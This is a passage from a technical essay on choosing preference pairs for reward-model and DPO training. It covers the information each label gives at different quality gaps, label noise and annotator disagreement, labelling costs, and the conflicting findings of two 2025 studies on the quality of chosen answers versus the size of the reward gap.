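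$$I(d) = p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

The information per label, $I(d)$, is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4. One label on two equally good answers gives as much information as about 14 labels on a pair with a gap of 4. After $n$ labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is about $1/\sqrt{n\,I(d)}$. Reducing it to half a point takes 16 labels if the answers are equally good, but about 226 if the gap is 4. At that gap the better answer wins 98% of the time, so only the rare wins by the worse answer help show whether the gap is 4 or 5.

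A reward model has to score answers that nobody has labeled, so it must learn which features of an answer matter and by how much. Developers seldom need to know exactly how far apart two particular answers are.

### Close in quality, different in content

Suppose that two answers differ in only one feature, such as the amount of relevant detail, and that each unit of it adds $w$ to the reward. If the answers differ by $\Delta$ units, the gap is $w\Delta$. A small change in $w$ changes the gap by $\Delta$ times as much, so the information about $w$ is

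$$I(w) = \Delta^2\,p(1-p)$$

The table gives both kinds of information when $w=1$.

| Gap | Labels that favor the better answer | Information about the gap | Information about the feature's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.235 | 0.059 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.197 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.439 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.283 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.089 |

A label on two nearly identical answers gives almost no information about the feature. Labels are most informative when the gap between the answers is about 2.4, where 92% of labels favor the better answer, and a gap of 4 is still more informative than a gap of 1. If quality depended on a single feature, developers should choose pairs with a fairly obvious winner.

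Real answers differ in many features, and these differences can cancel out. One answer about stale bread might explain the starch thoroughly but give no advice, while another barely explains it but recommends freezing the loaf. Suppose explanation and advice each have a weight of 1, and the first answer is three units ahead on explanation and three behind on advice. The gap is then zero, and the label's information about either weight is $9\times0.25=2.25$ if we already know the other. That is about five times the most that a pair differing in one feature can provide. By itself, the label only helps show which feature matters more, so the developer needs other pairs to learn how much each matters.

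The most valuable pairs are therefore close in quality but different in content. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind these methods, reaches the same conclusion from the same formula. Two random samples from a policy are often close in quality only because they are nearly the same answer, and labels on such pairs are worth little.

Shen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing which pairs to label. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten answers each, giving 22,500 possible pairs, and used each rule to pick between 125 and 1,000 of them. One rule picked the pairs whose predicted outcome was closest to 50%, and another picked those with the widest predicted gap. A third, D-optimal design, picked the set with the most Fisher information about the features in the reward model's last layer. Reward models trained on the D-optimal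 pairs ranked test answers better, and more consistently, than those trained on either the closest or the widest pairs. This held on two datasets and with answers from three language models.

A stronger reward model supplied the labels, so the experiment shows which pairs are informative but not how well people can label them. Shen and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts, where the labeller judges which answer responds better to its own prompt. Each label was then more informative under every selection rule, and the rule that picked the closest pairs gained most. This fits the calculation, because answers to different prompts differ more in content even when their predicted scores are nearly equal. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives another reason to compare across prompts, which is that the gaps are wider on average,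 so more of the labels are correct. Wider gaps are less likely to explain the gain for a rule that picks answers with nearly equal scores.

### The price at which a close label breaks even

So far, labels have varied only as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Labellers also misread answers and click the wrong button. If a fraction $e$ of labels flip at random, the labeller's recorded choice is A with probability $q=(1-e)p+e(1-p)$, and the same derivation gives

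$$I_e(d) = \frac{(1-2e)^2\,[p(1-p)]^2}{q(1-q)}$$

At a gap of 0, $p$ and $q$ are both one half, so random flips multiply the information by $(1-2e)^2$. If 20% of labels are flipped, the information falls from 0.25 to 0.09. That is about five times the 0.018 from an error-free label at a gap of 4, so the close label gives more information per dollar if it costs less than about five times as much. The table gives this break-even price as a multiple of the price of the error-free label.

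| Random flips on the close pair | Compared with an error-free label at gap 2 | Compared with an error-free label at gap 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 14.2 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 9.1 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 2.3 |
| 37% | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The close pair's advantage over a gap of 4 disappears at about 37% flips, and its advantage over a gap of 2 is already gone at 20%. For learning feature weights, these break-even prices also assume that the answers differ in content as much in the close pair as in the wide one. If the features differ twice as much in the wide pair, its label provides four times as much information about their weights, and the break-even price at 20% flips drops from 5.1 to 1.3.

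Label errors on the wide pair shift the comparison in favor of the close pair. Flipping 2% of labels at a gap of 4 cuts their information from 0.018 to 0.008, because a random flip is indistinguishable from one of the rare upsets that reveal the size of the gap. Labels from a model-size rule do contain some errors, since GPT-4o disagreed with Geng and colleagues' rule on about a fifth of pairs.

Fisher information also understates the value of wide pairs if the developer only needs to know which answer is better. A single error-free label at a gap of 4 picks the better answer 98% of the time. At a gap of 0.2, a developer would need more than 400 labels for the majority to be right that often.

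The calculation fails if the errors aren't random. Suppose labellers favour longer answers by the equivalent of 0.5 points of reward, and the shorter answer in a pair is better by 0.2 points. They will pick the longer answer 57% of the time, and collecting more labels will only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking. If the shorter answer is better by 4 points, the same bias lowers its share of the labels only from 98.2% to 97.1%.

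With a bias of $b$ and $n$ labels, the expected squared error of the estimated gap is about $b^2+1/(n\,I)$, where $I$ is the information per label. More labels shrink only the second term. With a bias of 0.5 and two equally good answers, the two terms are equal after 16 labels, so further labeling can at most halve the squared error. More labels also don't remove biases in constructed pairs, such as the formatting differences that Curci and colleagues found.

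### How reliable the labels are

Developers can't read the flip rate directly from how often labellers agree. If 64% of labels favor one answer, the gap might be 0.57 with no flips, or 1 with 20% flips. The prompt can also add noise. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, let the noise vary between prompts:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{k(x)}\right)$$

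$k(x)$ is larger for prompts that produce noisier judgments, perhaps because the request is unclear. When the gap is 0, doubling $k$ cuts the information a label gives about it to a quarter. The labels reveal only the ratio of the gap to $k$, so a pair can look close because its answers are equally good or because its prompt is ambiguous.

In *Llama 2*, accuracy fell gradually from the clearest pairs to the closest, and it fell more for Meta's safety reward model than for its helpfulness model. The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which each model picked the annotators' choice. Each model was tested on its own kind of data, safety or helpfulness.

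| Annotators' rating of the preferred answer | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |

Meta's team reported that annotators also agreed with each other more often on distinct answers than on similar ones. The team thought accuracy on distinct answers mattered most for improving the chat model.

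The figures for the closest pairs don't show how often the reward model was wrong, because the labels were probably unreliable too. If 60% of the labels and 70% of the model's choices were correct, and the errors in each were independent, the two would agree on only 54% of the pairs. A reward model could be considerably better than chance on close pairs and still score near 50% against single human labels.

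*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined individual annotators' judgments before anyone had filtered out disagreements. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and which penalizes large disagreements more. Kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. Annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even without counting pairs that drew only ties and slight preferences. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, some annotators significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other.

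Most of this disagreement wasn't random error. Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded the causes, often more than one per pair. Annotators wanted different amounts of detail in 38% of the MultiPref pairs and 44% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, and different formatting in 20% and 32%. Unclear prompts contributed to the disagreement in 20% and 22% of pairs, and errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%.

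People's tastes are likely to differ on pairs that are close in quality but different in content, which is a problem for the advice to choose such pairs. Collecting more labels will give a more precise estimate of how many people prefer each answer, but it won't establish that one is better. A standard reward model also doesn't represent such splits well. When Zhang and colleagues trained one on majority votes from MultiPref, it gave the answer it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. On pairs that divided the annotators, that probability was about as high as on pairs where they agreed.

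Expertise also affects individual labels. Two crowdworkers and two experts labeled each pair in MultiPref. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as having graduate degrees in the relevant field. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreement between the two groups on individual pairs, although both ranked the six models that wrote the answers in the same order. Labels can therefore be accurate enough to rank models but unreliable on individual pairs.

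Datasets can show much higher agreement after filtering. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for the 40,476 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five ratings per pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero, kept the three ratings that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points. They also recruited specialists for science, coding and languages other than English, which probably improved the labels, but the filter would have raised the kappa even without them.

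Khorasani and colleagues used HelpSteer3 to check whether stronger preferences are more reliable. They left out one annotator at a time and, when the remaining annotators all favored the same answer, checked whether the omitted annotator agreed. That annotator agreed 96.35% of the time when the others' preferences were weak, and 100% of the time when they were moderate or strong.

These figures are weak evidence about ordinary labels, and the filter is enough to explain the 100%. If two of the three ratings favor the same answer by more than 1.5 points on average, a third rating for the other answer would make the spread larger than two points, and the dataset's creators would have dropped the pair. A pair could keep a vote for the other answer only if the two agreeing ratings were both "slightly better". Khorasani and colleagues note that the result also applies only where the remaining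 annotators agreed.

Strength ratings may depend on who collects them. Ratings from Scale AI's annotators clustered around "better", while the averaged ratings from Translated's annotators, who handled the multilingual pairs, clustered around no preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers closer in quality. A developer who selects pairs by reported strength could be selecting partly by which company rated them.

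AI judges are cheaper than human annotators, and in older tests they agreed with people about as often on similar answers as on others. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct matched the human choice on 64.8% of pairs with similar answers and 65.9% of pairs with English prompts. But similar answers can still differ greatly in quality if one contains a serious mistake. On Meta's helpfulness test, which used Llama 2-Chat's own outputs, GPT-4 matched the annotators on 58.6% of pairs, compared with 63.2% for the reward model Meta had trained for the purpose. Current judges are much stronger, but the reliability of the human labels limits how high any judge can score on such a test.

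AI judges' errors are also partly systematic. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to write like it. Zhang and colleagues found that AI judges consistently pick a winner even when people are divided, and penalize models that ask for clarification of an unclear request. Running such a judge many times on a close pair would give a stable label but not a more accurate one.

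### What a human label costs

Human annotators spend much of their labeling time reading. In HelpSteer3, the conversation before the answers averages 2,638 characters and each answer averages 1,695, so an annotator reads about 1,000 words per pair. At 250 words a minute, three to five annotators would spend four minutes each, or 12 to 20 minutes in total. They also had to write a short justification. They could look up facts on the web but couldn't use AI tools.

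Suppose an annotator costs $50 an hour, an invented round figure. Reading alone costs about $3.30 per label, or $10 to $17 per pair. Geng and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o's labels for the Tülu 3 data cost about four cents per prompt, so each human label costs roughly 90 times as much. Even an error-free label on a close pair is worth only about 14 times as much as one at a gap of 4. On these figures, paying people to label close pairs makes sense only if the cheap labels are biased or if the close pairs differ much more in content.

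Some human labels are also unusable. In MultiPref, 26% of annotations are ties, which reward-model training usually ignores, so each usable label costs 36% more than an annotation. Filters like HelpSteer3's raise the cost further by discarding up to two of every five ratings.

Close pairs are expensive to label when people do the work, but an AI judge can label one for about the same few cents as a wide pair. The cost therefore gives a developer who trusts the judge little reason to avoid close pairs. Wang, Zeng and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data in 2025, which suggests that these companies didn't think AI judges could fully replace them.

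### Better labels or better answers

Instead of paying for better labels, a developer can pay for stronger models to write the answers. Ivison and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the quality of the preferences matters more than the quality of the answers. They used DPO to train Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, on each of 14 preference datasets and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks. The model averaged 56.8 before preference training, and it improved most with UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4.

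Researchers sorted the models that wrote UltraFeedback's answers into strong, middle and weak groups, then built a set of preference pairs from each group's answers to 10,000 prompts. GPT-4's scores determined the labels in all three sets.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Strong models' answers, 10,000 prompts | 57.3 |
| Middle models' answers, 10,000 prompts | 58.1 |
| Weak models' answers, 10,000 prompts | 57.5 |
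| Full UltraFeedback, one overall score per answer | 60.3 |
| Full UltraFeedback, average of scores for separate qualities | 61.0 |

Stronger answers didn't help. In the full dataset, choosing pairs by GPT-4's average score across qualities such as helpfulness and truthfulness worked better than choosing them by its overall score.

This is weak evidence that labels matter more than answers. The change in scoring raised the average by 0.7 points, while the three groups of models differed by up to 0.8. The change also affected both which answers the pairs contained and which one each pair favored. Scores varied more across the 14 datasets, but those datasets differed in their prompts, answers and size as well as their labels. For example, training on HelpSteer's 9,270 human-labeled pairs gave a score of 58.0, almost the same as the 58.1 from 158,530 pairs in an older human-labeled dataset.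 Better labeling may explain much of that, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect.

### Difficult pairs and mislabeled pairs

Some pairs may do harm even if their labels are correct. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, argue that preference data can be too difficult for a model to learn from. To measure difficulty, they split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and recorded its loss on the other half. They did this for three splits and averaged the losses. The difficulty ranking was stable, since different models learned the pairs in much the same order.

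They then trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets, and all four did better without the most difficult pairs. On UltraFeedback, adding the harder half of the data lowered the win rate by 9.4% overall. Selective DPO, their method of training only on the easier pairs, raised Mistral-7B's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% with ordinary DPO to 27.1%, and Llama-3-8B's from 18.2% to 24.9%. The order of the easy pairs mattered little, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard ones.

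This isn't direct evidence against close pairs, because a pair can be difficult by this measure without being close. The loss is 0.69 for a tie and rises above that only if the model ranks the answers the opposite way from the label, so the hardest pairs are those where the trained models' rankings contradict the label most strongly. Such a pair might involve a subtle point that the model misses, a matter of taste, or a wrong label.

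Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels caused the drop in performance by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped, so they concluded that mislabeling wasn't the main cause. But reversing every label helps only if more than half of them are wrong. If 30% of the hard pairs had wrong labels, reversing every label would leave 70% wrong. The test therefore rules out that most of the hard labels were wrong, but not that a large minority were.

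A more selective correction gives better evidence for their view. Reversing only the labels that contradicted the reward model ArmoRM's scores raised the length-controlled win rate by just 0.3 points for Mistral and 0.9 for Llama, far less than leaving out the hard half did. However, ArmoRM also makes errors, and the model learns little from either label when two answers are about equally good, so leaving out such a pair could help more than correcting it.

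The strongest evidence that difficulty itself does harm comes from comparing models of different sizes. Using a small, carefully curated dataset, Gao and colleagues estimated that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model did best with the easiest 64% of pairs and a 14-billion-parameter one with the easiest 81%. A label's accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it, so some pairs seem to help the large model and harm the small one. But each model had its own difficulty ranking, and a larger model may be better at ranking mislabeled pairs as the most difficult, which would let it use more of the data before reaching them.

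However, the hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, than in the curated dataset. Wrong labels probably cause some of the harm, but not all of it. Training only on hard pairs that several careful annotators have relabeled and agreed on would show how much of the harm remains when the labels are right.

Researchers also disagree about how useful this kind of filtering is. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) argues that earlier methods, including Gao and colleagues', haven't improved performance reliably. It measures difficulty by the difference between the rewards that DPO implies for the two answers. A pair that the model confidently ranks against its label has a high loss but also a wide reward gap, so the two measures can rank pairs very differently. A developer who filters out "difficult" pairs may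 therefore remove close calls, confident disagreements or labeling errors, depending on the measure.

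## Whether the gap or the quality of the chosen answer does the work

Two studies from 2025 disagree about whether developers building preference pairs should focus on better chosen answers or on a wider gap between chosen and rejected answers, although both ran DPO on the same model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Geng and colleagues concluded that the gap matters more once the chosen answers are about as good as the policy's own. Pan and colleagues concluded that the quality of the chosen answers matters most and that the rejected answers matter much less.

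### Changing one answer at a time

Pan and colleagues gathered answers from several sources to 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts and scored them with a 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork. For each prompt they sorted five answers into tiers called best (average score −0.93), high (−3.22), medium (−4.18), low (−4.90) and worst (−8.54). They then trained the policy on pairs from different tiers, with the same settings each time, and averaged three runs per dataset. Before training, the policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

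With the best answer always chosen, the win rate was 33.6% when the rejected answer came from the high tier and 36.5% when it came from the worst tier. With the worst answer always rejected, the win rate rose from 25.8% to 36.5% as the chosen answer went from low to best, but the gap also widened. Comparing best-over-low pairs with low-over-worst pairs is fairer because their gaps are similar (4.0 and 3.6). Their win rates were 34.5% and 25.8%, respectively.

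Six further datasets separate the two factors more deliberately.

| Average score of chosen answers | Average gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

When the gap between chosen and rejected answers was nearly the same, higher-quality chosen answers added 8.7 points (33.0 against 24.3) and 7.1 points (28.4 against 21.3). Widening the gap while holding chosen quality at what Pan and colleagues treat as constant added 4.6 and 3.0 points. When the chosen answers were identical, widening the gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points.

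The middle pair of figures overstates the effect of the gap, because the chosen answers in the wide-gap datasets were also better, by 0.6 and 1.4 points of reward. In the first comparison, each extra point of reward for the chosen answers went with 2.3 to 4.0 more points of win rate. At that rate, better chosen answers explain up to half of the 4.6-point gain and all of the 3.0-point gain. The cleanest tests of the gap are the comparisons with identical chosen answers, where each extra point of gap raised the win rate by less than one point.

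Pan and colleagues also replaced a tenth of the pairs with pairs that included the policy's own output. They sampled eight answers to a prompt, kept the one with the highest score, and paired it with the original chosen answer. The higher-scoring of the two became the chosen answer and the other became the rejected one. This raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the original chosen answers came from the best tier, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Doubling the share of these pairs to 20% did not raise the win rate further in either case.

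The 4.9-point gain from a tenth of the data is larger than any gain from widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers the same. These pairs were probably closer than the ones they replaced, since the policy's answer was the best of eight samples. It's less clear why they helped. Some of the gain may come from better chosen answers, because the procedure can replace them, although the paper elsewhere describes them as unchanged. The size of the small gain with poor chosen answers is also uncertain, because the baseline of 25.8% is the result for low-over-worst pairs but the average score listed beside it belongs to the medium tier. If the baseline should be the medium-over-worst result of 26.7%, the gain would be 1.0 point.

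### Which policy minimizes the DPO loss

To explain their results, Pan and colleagues worked out which policy DPO would reach with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network. The DPO loss trains the policy to recognize which of two answers is the chosen one. Suppose an answer $y$ appears among the chosen answers with probability $\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y|x)$ and among the rejected ones with probability $\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y|x)$, and that the two answers in a pair are independent. The true odds that A is the chosen answer and B the rejected one, rather than the reverse, are then

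$$\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(A|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{rejected}}(A|x)}{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(B|x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{rejected}}(B|x)}$$

The loss is lowest when the policy's implied odds match these for every pair, which gives

$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{chosen}}(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{rejected}}(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The trained policy is the reference model with each answer reweighted by how much more common it is among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones. This holds whether or not the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. A smaller $\beta$ makes the reweighting stronger.

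Pan and colleagues take the formula to mean that the chosen answers limit what DPO can achieve. They point out that if $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels and the trained policy equals the distribution of chosen answers. They don't expect the policy's answers to be much better than the chosen ones.

The formula supports that remark only in the special case. For example, a prompt might have three possible answers, worth 2 (good), 1 (fair) and 0 (poor), and the chosen answers might be worse on average than the reference model's.

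| | Good | Fair | Poor | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 50% | 20% | 1.10 |
| Chosen answers | 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.90 |
| Rejected answers | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Ratio of chosen to rejected | 2 | 1 | 0.75 | |
| Trained policy, $\beta=1$ | 48% | 40% | 12% | 1.36 |
| Trained policy, $\beta=0.1$ | 99.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 2.00 |

Imitating the chosen answers would lower the average quality to 0.90. DPO raises it above that of both the chosen answers and the reference model, even with $\beta=1$. Setting $\beta=0.1$, as Pan and colleagues did in their experiments, raises the ratio to the tenth power, so the policy almost always gives the good answer.

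The remark also conflicts with experimental results. In the best dataset that Geng and colleagues built from weak models, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers. That model scores 17.8 on AlpacaEval 2, while the policy trained on the dataset scored 36.1.

But the formula doesn't show that a gap in average quality is enough, either. Suppose the reference model is the same and the chosen answers are 50% good, 44% fair and 6% poor, while the rejected ones are 40% good, 57% fair and 3% poor. The chosen answers are better on average, 1.44 against 1.37. But poor answers are twice as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, while good answers are only 1.25 times as common. With $\beta=0.1$, the trained policy would give the poor answer 98.6% of the time. A rare fault that appears slightly more often in the stronger model's answers could in principle become just as dominant, although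 real training stops long before that extreme.

In the formula, halving an answer's share of the rejected answers also has the same effect as doubling its share of the chosen ones, so the formula alone can't explain why chosen answers should matter more. Pan and colleagues make a narrower argument that is sound. If the rejected answers are already bad, making them worse mostly changes the ratio for answers that are rare among the chosen ones, and the policy will rarely produce those anyway. This fits the small effect of moving the rejected answer between tiers.

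In a real dataset, nearly every answer appears only once, as either chosen or rejected, so its ratio is infinite or zero. What the policy learns then depends on how the network generalizes to similar answers. According to another of the paper's theorems, DPO can't change the probability of a good answer that never appears in the pairs, but the proof ignores this generalization and assumes that each answer's log-probability can move independently of the others. In a network, the probabilities of similar answers move together, and all the probabilities have to sum to one in any case. The theorem is a reasonable warning about coverage, but it doesn't prove that a policy can't learn to give better answers than any in its data.

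### When DPO is almost imitation

Pan and colleagues give a second argument that chosen answers are important. Suppose a developer has a fixed set of good answers, perhaps from experts, and pairs each with a fresh sample from the current policy as the rejected answer. Pan and colleagues prove that DPO then does nearly the same thing as supervised fine-tuning on the good answers.

The gradient of the DPO loss, the direction of steepest increase, is

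$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[w\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_c|x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_r|x)\big)\Big]$$

where $w$ is the probability that the policy's implied rewards give to the wrong ranking. When $\beta$ is small and training has just begun, $w$ is close to one half for every pair. The part for the rejected answers is then proportional to the average of $\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$ over the policy's own answers, and that average is zero:

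$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y|x)=\nabla 1=0$$

DPO pushes down the probability of each of the policy's answers in proportion to how often the policy gives it. These pushes cancel because the probabilities must still sum to one. This leaves the push towards the chosen answers, which is the SFT gradient, and a weak penalty for moving away from the reference model.

In the experiment, SFT and DPO with on-policy rejected answers gave similar results. Using the best-tier answers to UltraFeedback prompts, SFT reached a win rate of 35.8% and DPO reached 37.6%. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, they reached 18.7% and 19.0%. On four other benchmarks, the methods were within one point of each other.

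The approximation gets worse as the policy learns to separate the pairs. If training has moved the log-probabilities of the two answers 30 apart, a small change for answers of several hundred tokens, then with $\beta=0.1$ the weight $w$ falls from 0.5 to 0.05. The pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly then count far more than the rest, and the pushes on the rejected answers no longer cancel.

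The theorem also doesn't cover rejected answers from a weaker model, because their average gradient isn't zero. Geng and colleagues used such rejected answers and found that DPO with chosen answers from a 3B model improved the policy more than SFT on a 72B model's answers. The results of Pan and colleagues also show that the rejected answers contributed something beyond imitation of the chosen ones. With the same best-tier chosen answers, DPO against worst-tier answers beat SFT by only 0.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, but by 3.2 on knowledge questions, 3.3 on following precise instructions and 5.1 on truthfulness.

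### Why both answers can become less likely

DPO can also make the chosen answers less likely, because its loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 40, the loss with $\beta=0.1$ is 0.05. The loss would be the same if the chosen answer's log-probability had risen by 30 and the rejected answer's had not changed.

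In one of their experiments, Tajwar and colleagues saw both the chosen and the rejected answers lose probability, and Yan and colleagues traced the effect to wording that the two answers share. The formula for the best policy predicts something similar even without shared wording. In the three-answer example, fair answers make up half of the chosen answers and half of the rejected ones. With $\beta=0.1$, the policy almost stops giving them. The policy becomes nearly perfect, but the average log-probability of the chosen answers falls from −1.07 to −6.28, and that of the rejected answers from −1.11 to −7.30.

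Whether a fall in both likelihoods indicates failure therefore depends on where the probability goes. In the example with the rare fault, it goes to the poor answers.

Geng and colleagues suspect that the fall in both answers' likelihoods does most harm when both answers are much better than the policy's own. If so, weak pairs are safer, because a policy loses little by becoming less likely to give answers worse than its own. But the strength of the chosen answers can't be the only cause of the harm in their two failed datasets, because pairs that set the same 72B model's answers against those of smaller models still improved the policy. Measuring where the lost probability went would test the idea, but they report only that both likelihoods fell.

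### What could reconcile the two studies

The two conclusions may apply to different ranges of quality. Geng and colleagues also found smaller gains when the chosen answers were much weaker than the policy's own, so the findings conflict only for chosen answers above that level. Pan and colleagues don't report how Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own answers score on their scale, so it is unclear which of their quality tiers are above that level.

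Four of their datasets have nearly equal gaps, between 3.5 and 4.0, and show a possible leveling off:

| Average score of chosen answers | −5.15 | −4.90 | −2.98 | −0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 24.3 | 25.8 | 33.0 | 34.5 |

Raising the chosen answers' score from about −5 to −3 added at least seven points, and raising it further to about −1 added only 1.5. If the policy's own answers score around −3, both studies could be right. But when the rejected answers always came from the worst tier, moving the chosen answers from the high tier to the best still added 5.6 points, and the wider gap probably explains only part of that. Scoring a few thousand of the policy's own samples with the same reward model would help settle the question.

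The choice of benchmark accounts for some of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues rest their argument mainly on AlpacaEval 2, which is one of the 11 benchmarks that Geng and colleagues averaged. The table shows the change in score on each benchmark in the tier experiment with UltraFeedback prompts.

| Benchmark | Chosen fixed at best, rejected from high to worst | Rejected fixed at worst, chosen from low to best |
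|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | +2.9 | +10.7 |
| Knowledge | +2.3 | +3.4 |
| Precise instructions | +1.4 | +0.9 |
| Truthfulness | +3.5 | +6.1 |
| Grade-school arithmetic | +1.4 | +1.1 |

Excluding AlpacaEval 2, making the rejected answers worse added 2.2 points on average, while making the chosen answers better, which also widened the gap, added 2.9. The six matched datasets provide weaker evidence that the gap matters. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen answers the same changed the scores for knowledge and precise instructions by less than one point, while using better chosen answers at the larger gap raised both scores by about three points.

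The benchmark cannot be the whole explanation either. On AlpacaEval 2 itself, the model trained on pairs from two small Qwen models scored 36.1 and the one trained on the original Tülu 3 data scored 32.8, even though GPT-4o rated the chosen answers in the Tülu 3 data more highly.

The studies also measure quality differently. To study the gap, Geng and colleagues compared models' average GPT-4o scores and always used the larger model's answer as the chosen one. Pan and colleagues used a reward model to pick the individual answers in each tier, so their best tier contains more of the traits that the reward model scores highly. If the AlpacaEval 2 judge scores the same traits highly, the effect of "quality" on the win rate will look larger than it is. In defense of the reward model, they tested it on 10,000 prompts where its rankings differed from those of a language-model judge, and policies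 trained on the reward model's selections did better. This shows that the scores are useful for choosing training data, but the result could also occur because the reward model and the evaluation judge score the same traits highly.

Differences in training may also matter. Pan and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ throughout. Geng and colleagues tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ separately for each dataset, and used a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length. For an answer of 700 tokens, their smaller setting of $\beta=5$ is roughly equivalent to 0.007 in ordinary DPO, a penalty about 14 times weaker. The formula for the best policy implies that a weaker penalty lets the policy move further past its chosen answers. The most direct test would be to train on both groups' datasets with both settings, which nobody seems to have done.

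For now, Pan and colleagues give good evidence that a developer choosing from a pool of scored answers should care more about the quality of the chosen answer than about finding a worse one to reject. They don't show that a trained model can't become better than the chosen answers, and the results with weak pairs are strong evidence that it can.

### The gap relative to everything else that differs

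Both studies describe a pair by the quality of its two answers, but the answers also differ in ways that have nothing to do with quality. Huang and Goyal propose a measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM), that compares the gap with the total difference between the answers:

$$\text{DCRM}=\frac{\sigma(r_\Delta)-0.5}{e_\Delta+p_\Delta+1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' ArmoRM scores. The edit distance, $e_\Delta$, is the number of tokens that need inserting, deleting or replacing to turn one answer into the other, and $p_\Delta$ is the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities under the reference model. Two bread answers that differ only in the sentence about starch would have a high DCRM if one of them gets the cause right, while two answers with the same score gap but nothing in common would have a low one.

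Huang and Goyal trained three small chat models on datasets built in different ways. Datasets with a higher average DCRM tended to give larger gains on AlpacaEval, with a correlation of 0.59. The correlation was 0.43 for the reward gap alone, −0.51 for edit distance and −0.55 for the difference in log-probability. The table gives length-controlled win rates for two of the models. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, so these figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

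| Preference pairs | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 14.2 |
| Best and worst of five own answers | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Best and worst of five from Gemma-2-9B | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B against Mistral-7B, labeled by ArmoRM | 14.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B always over Mistral-7B | 13.3 | 10.3 |

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, pairs of its own answers worked far better than pairs from Gemma-2-9B, a much stronger model, so the quality of the chosen answer clearly wasn't the main factor in that case. For the smaller Llama, pairs of Gemma's answers worked slightly better than pairs of its own, even though their reward gap was less than half as wide.

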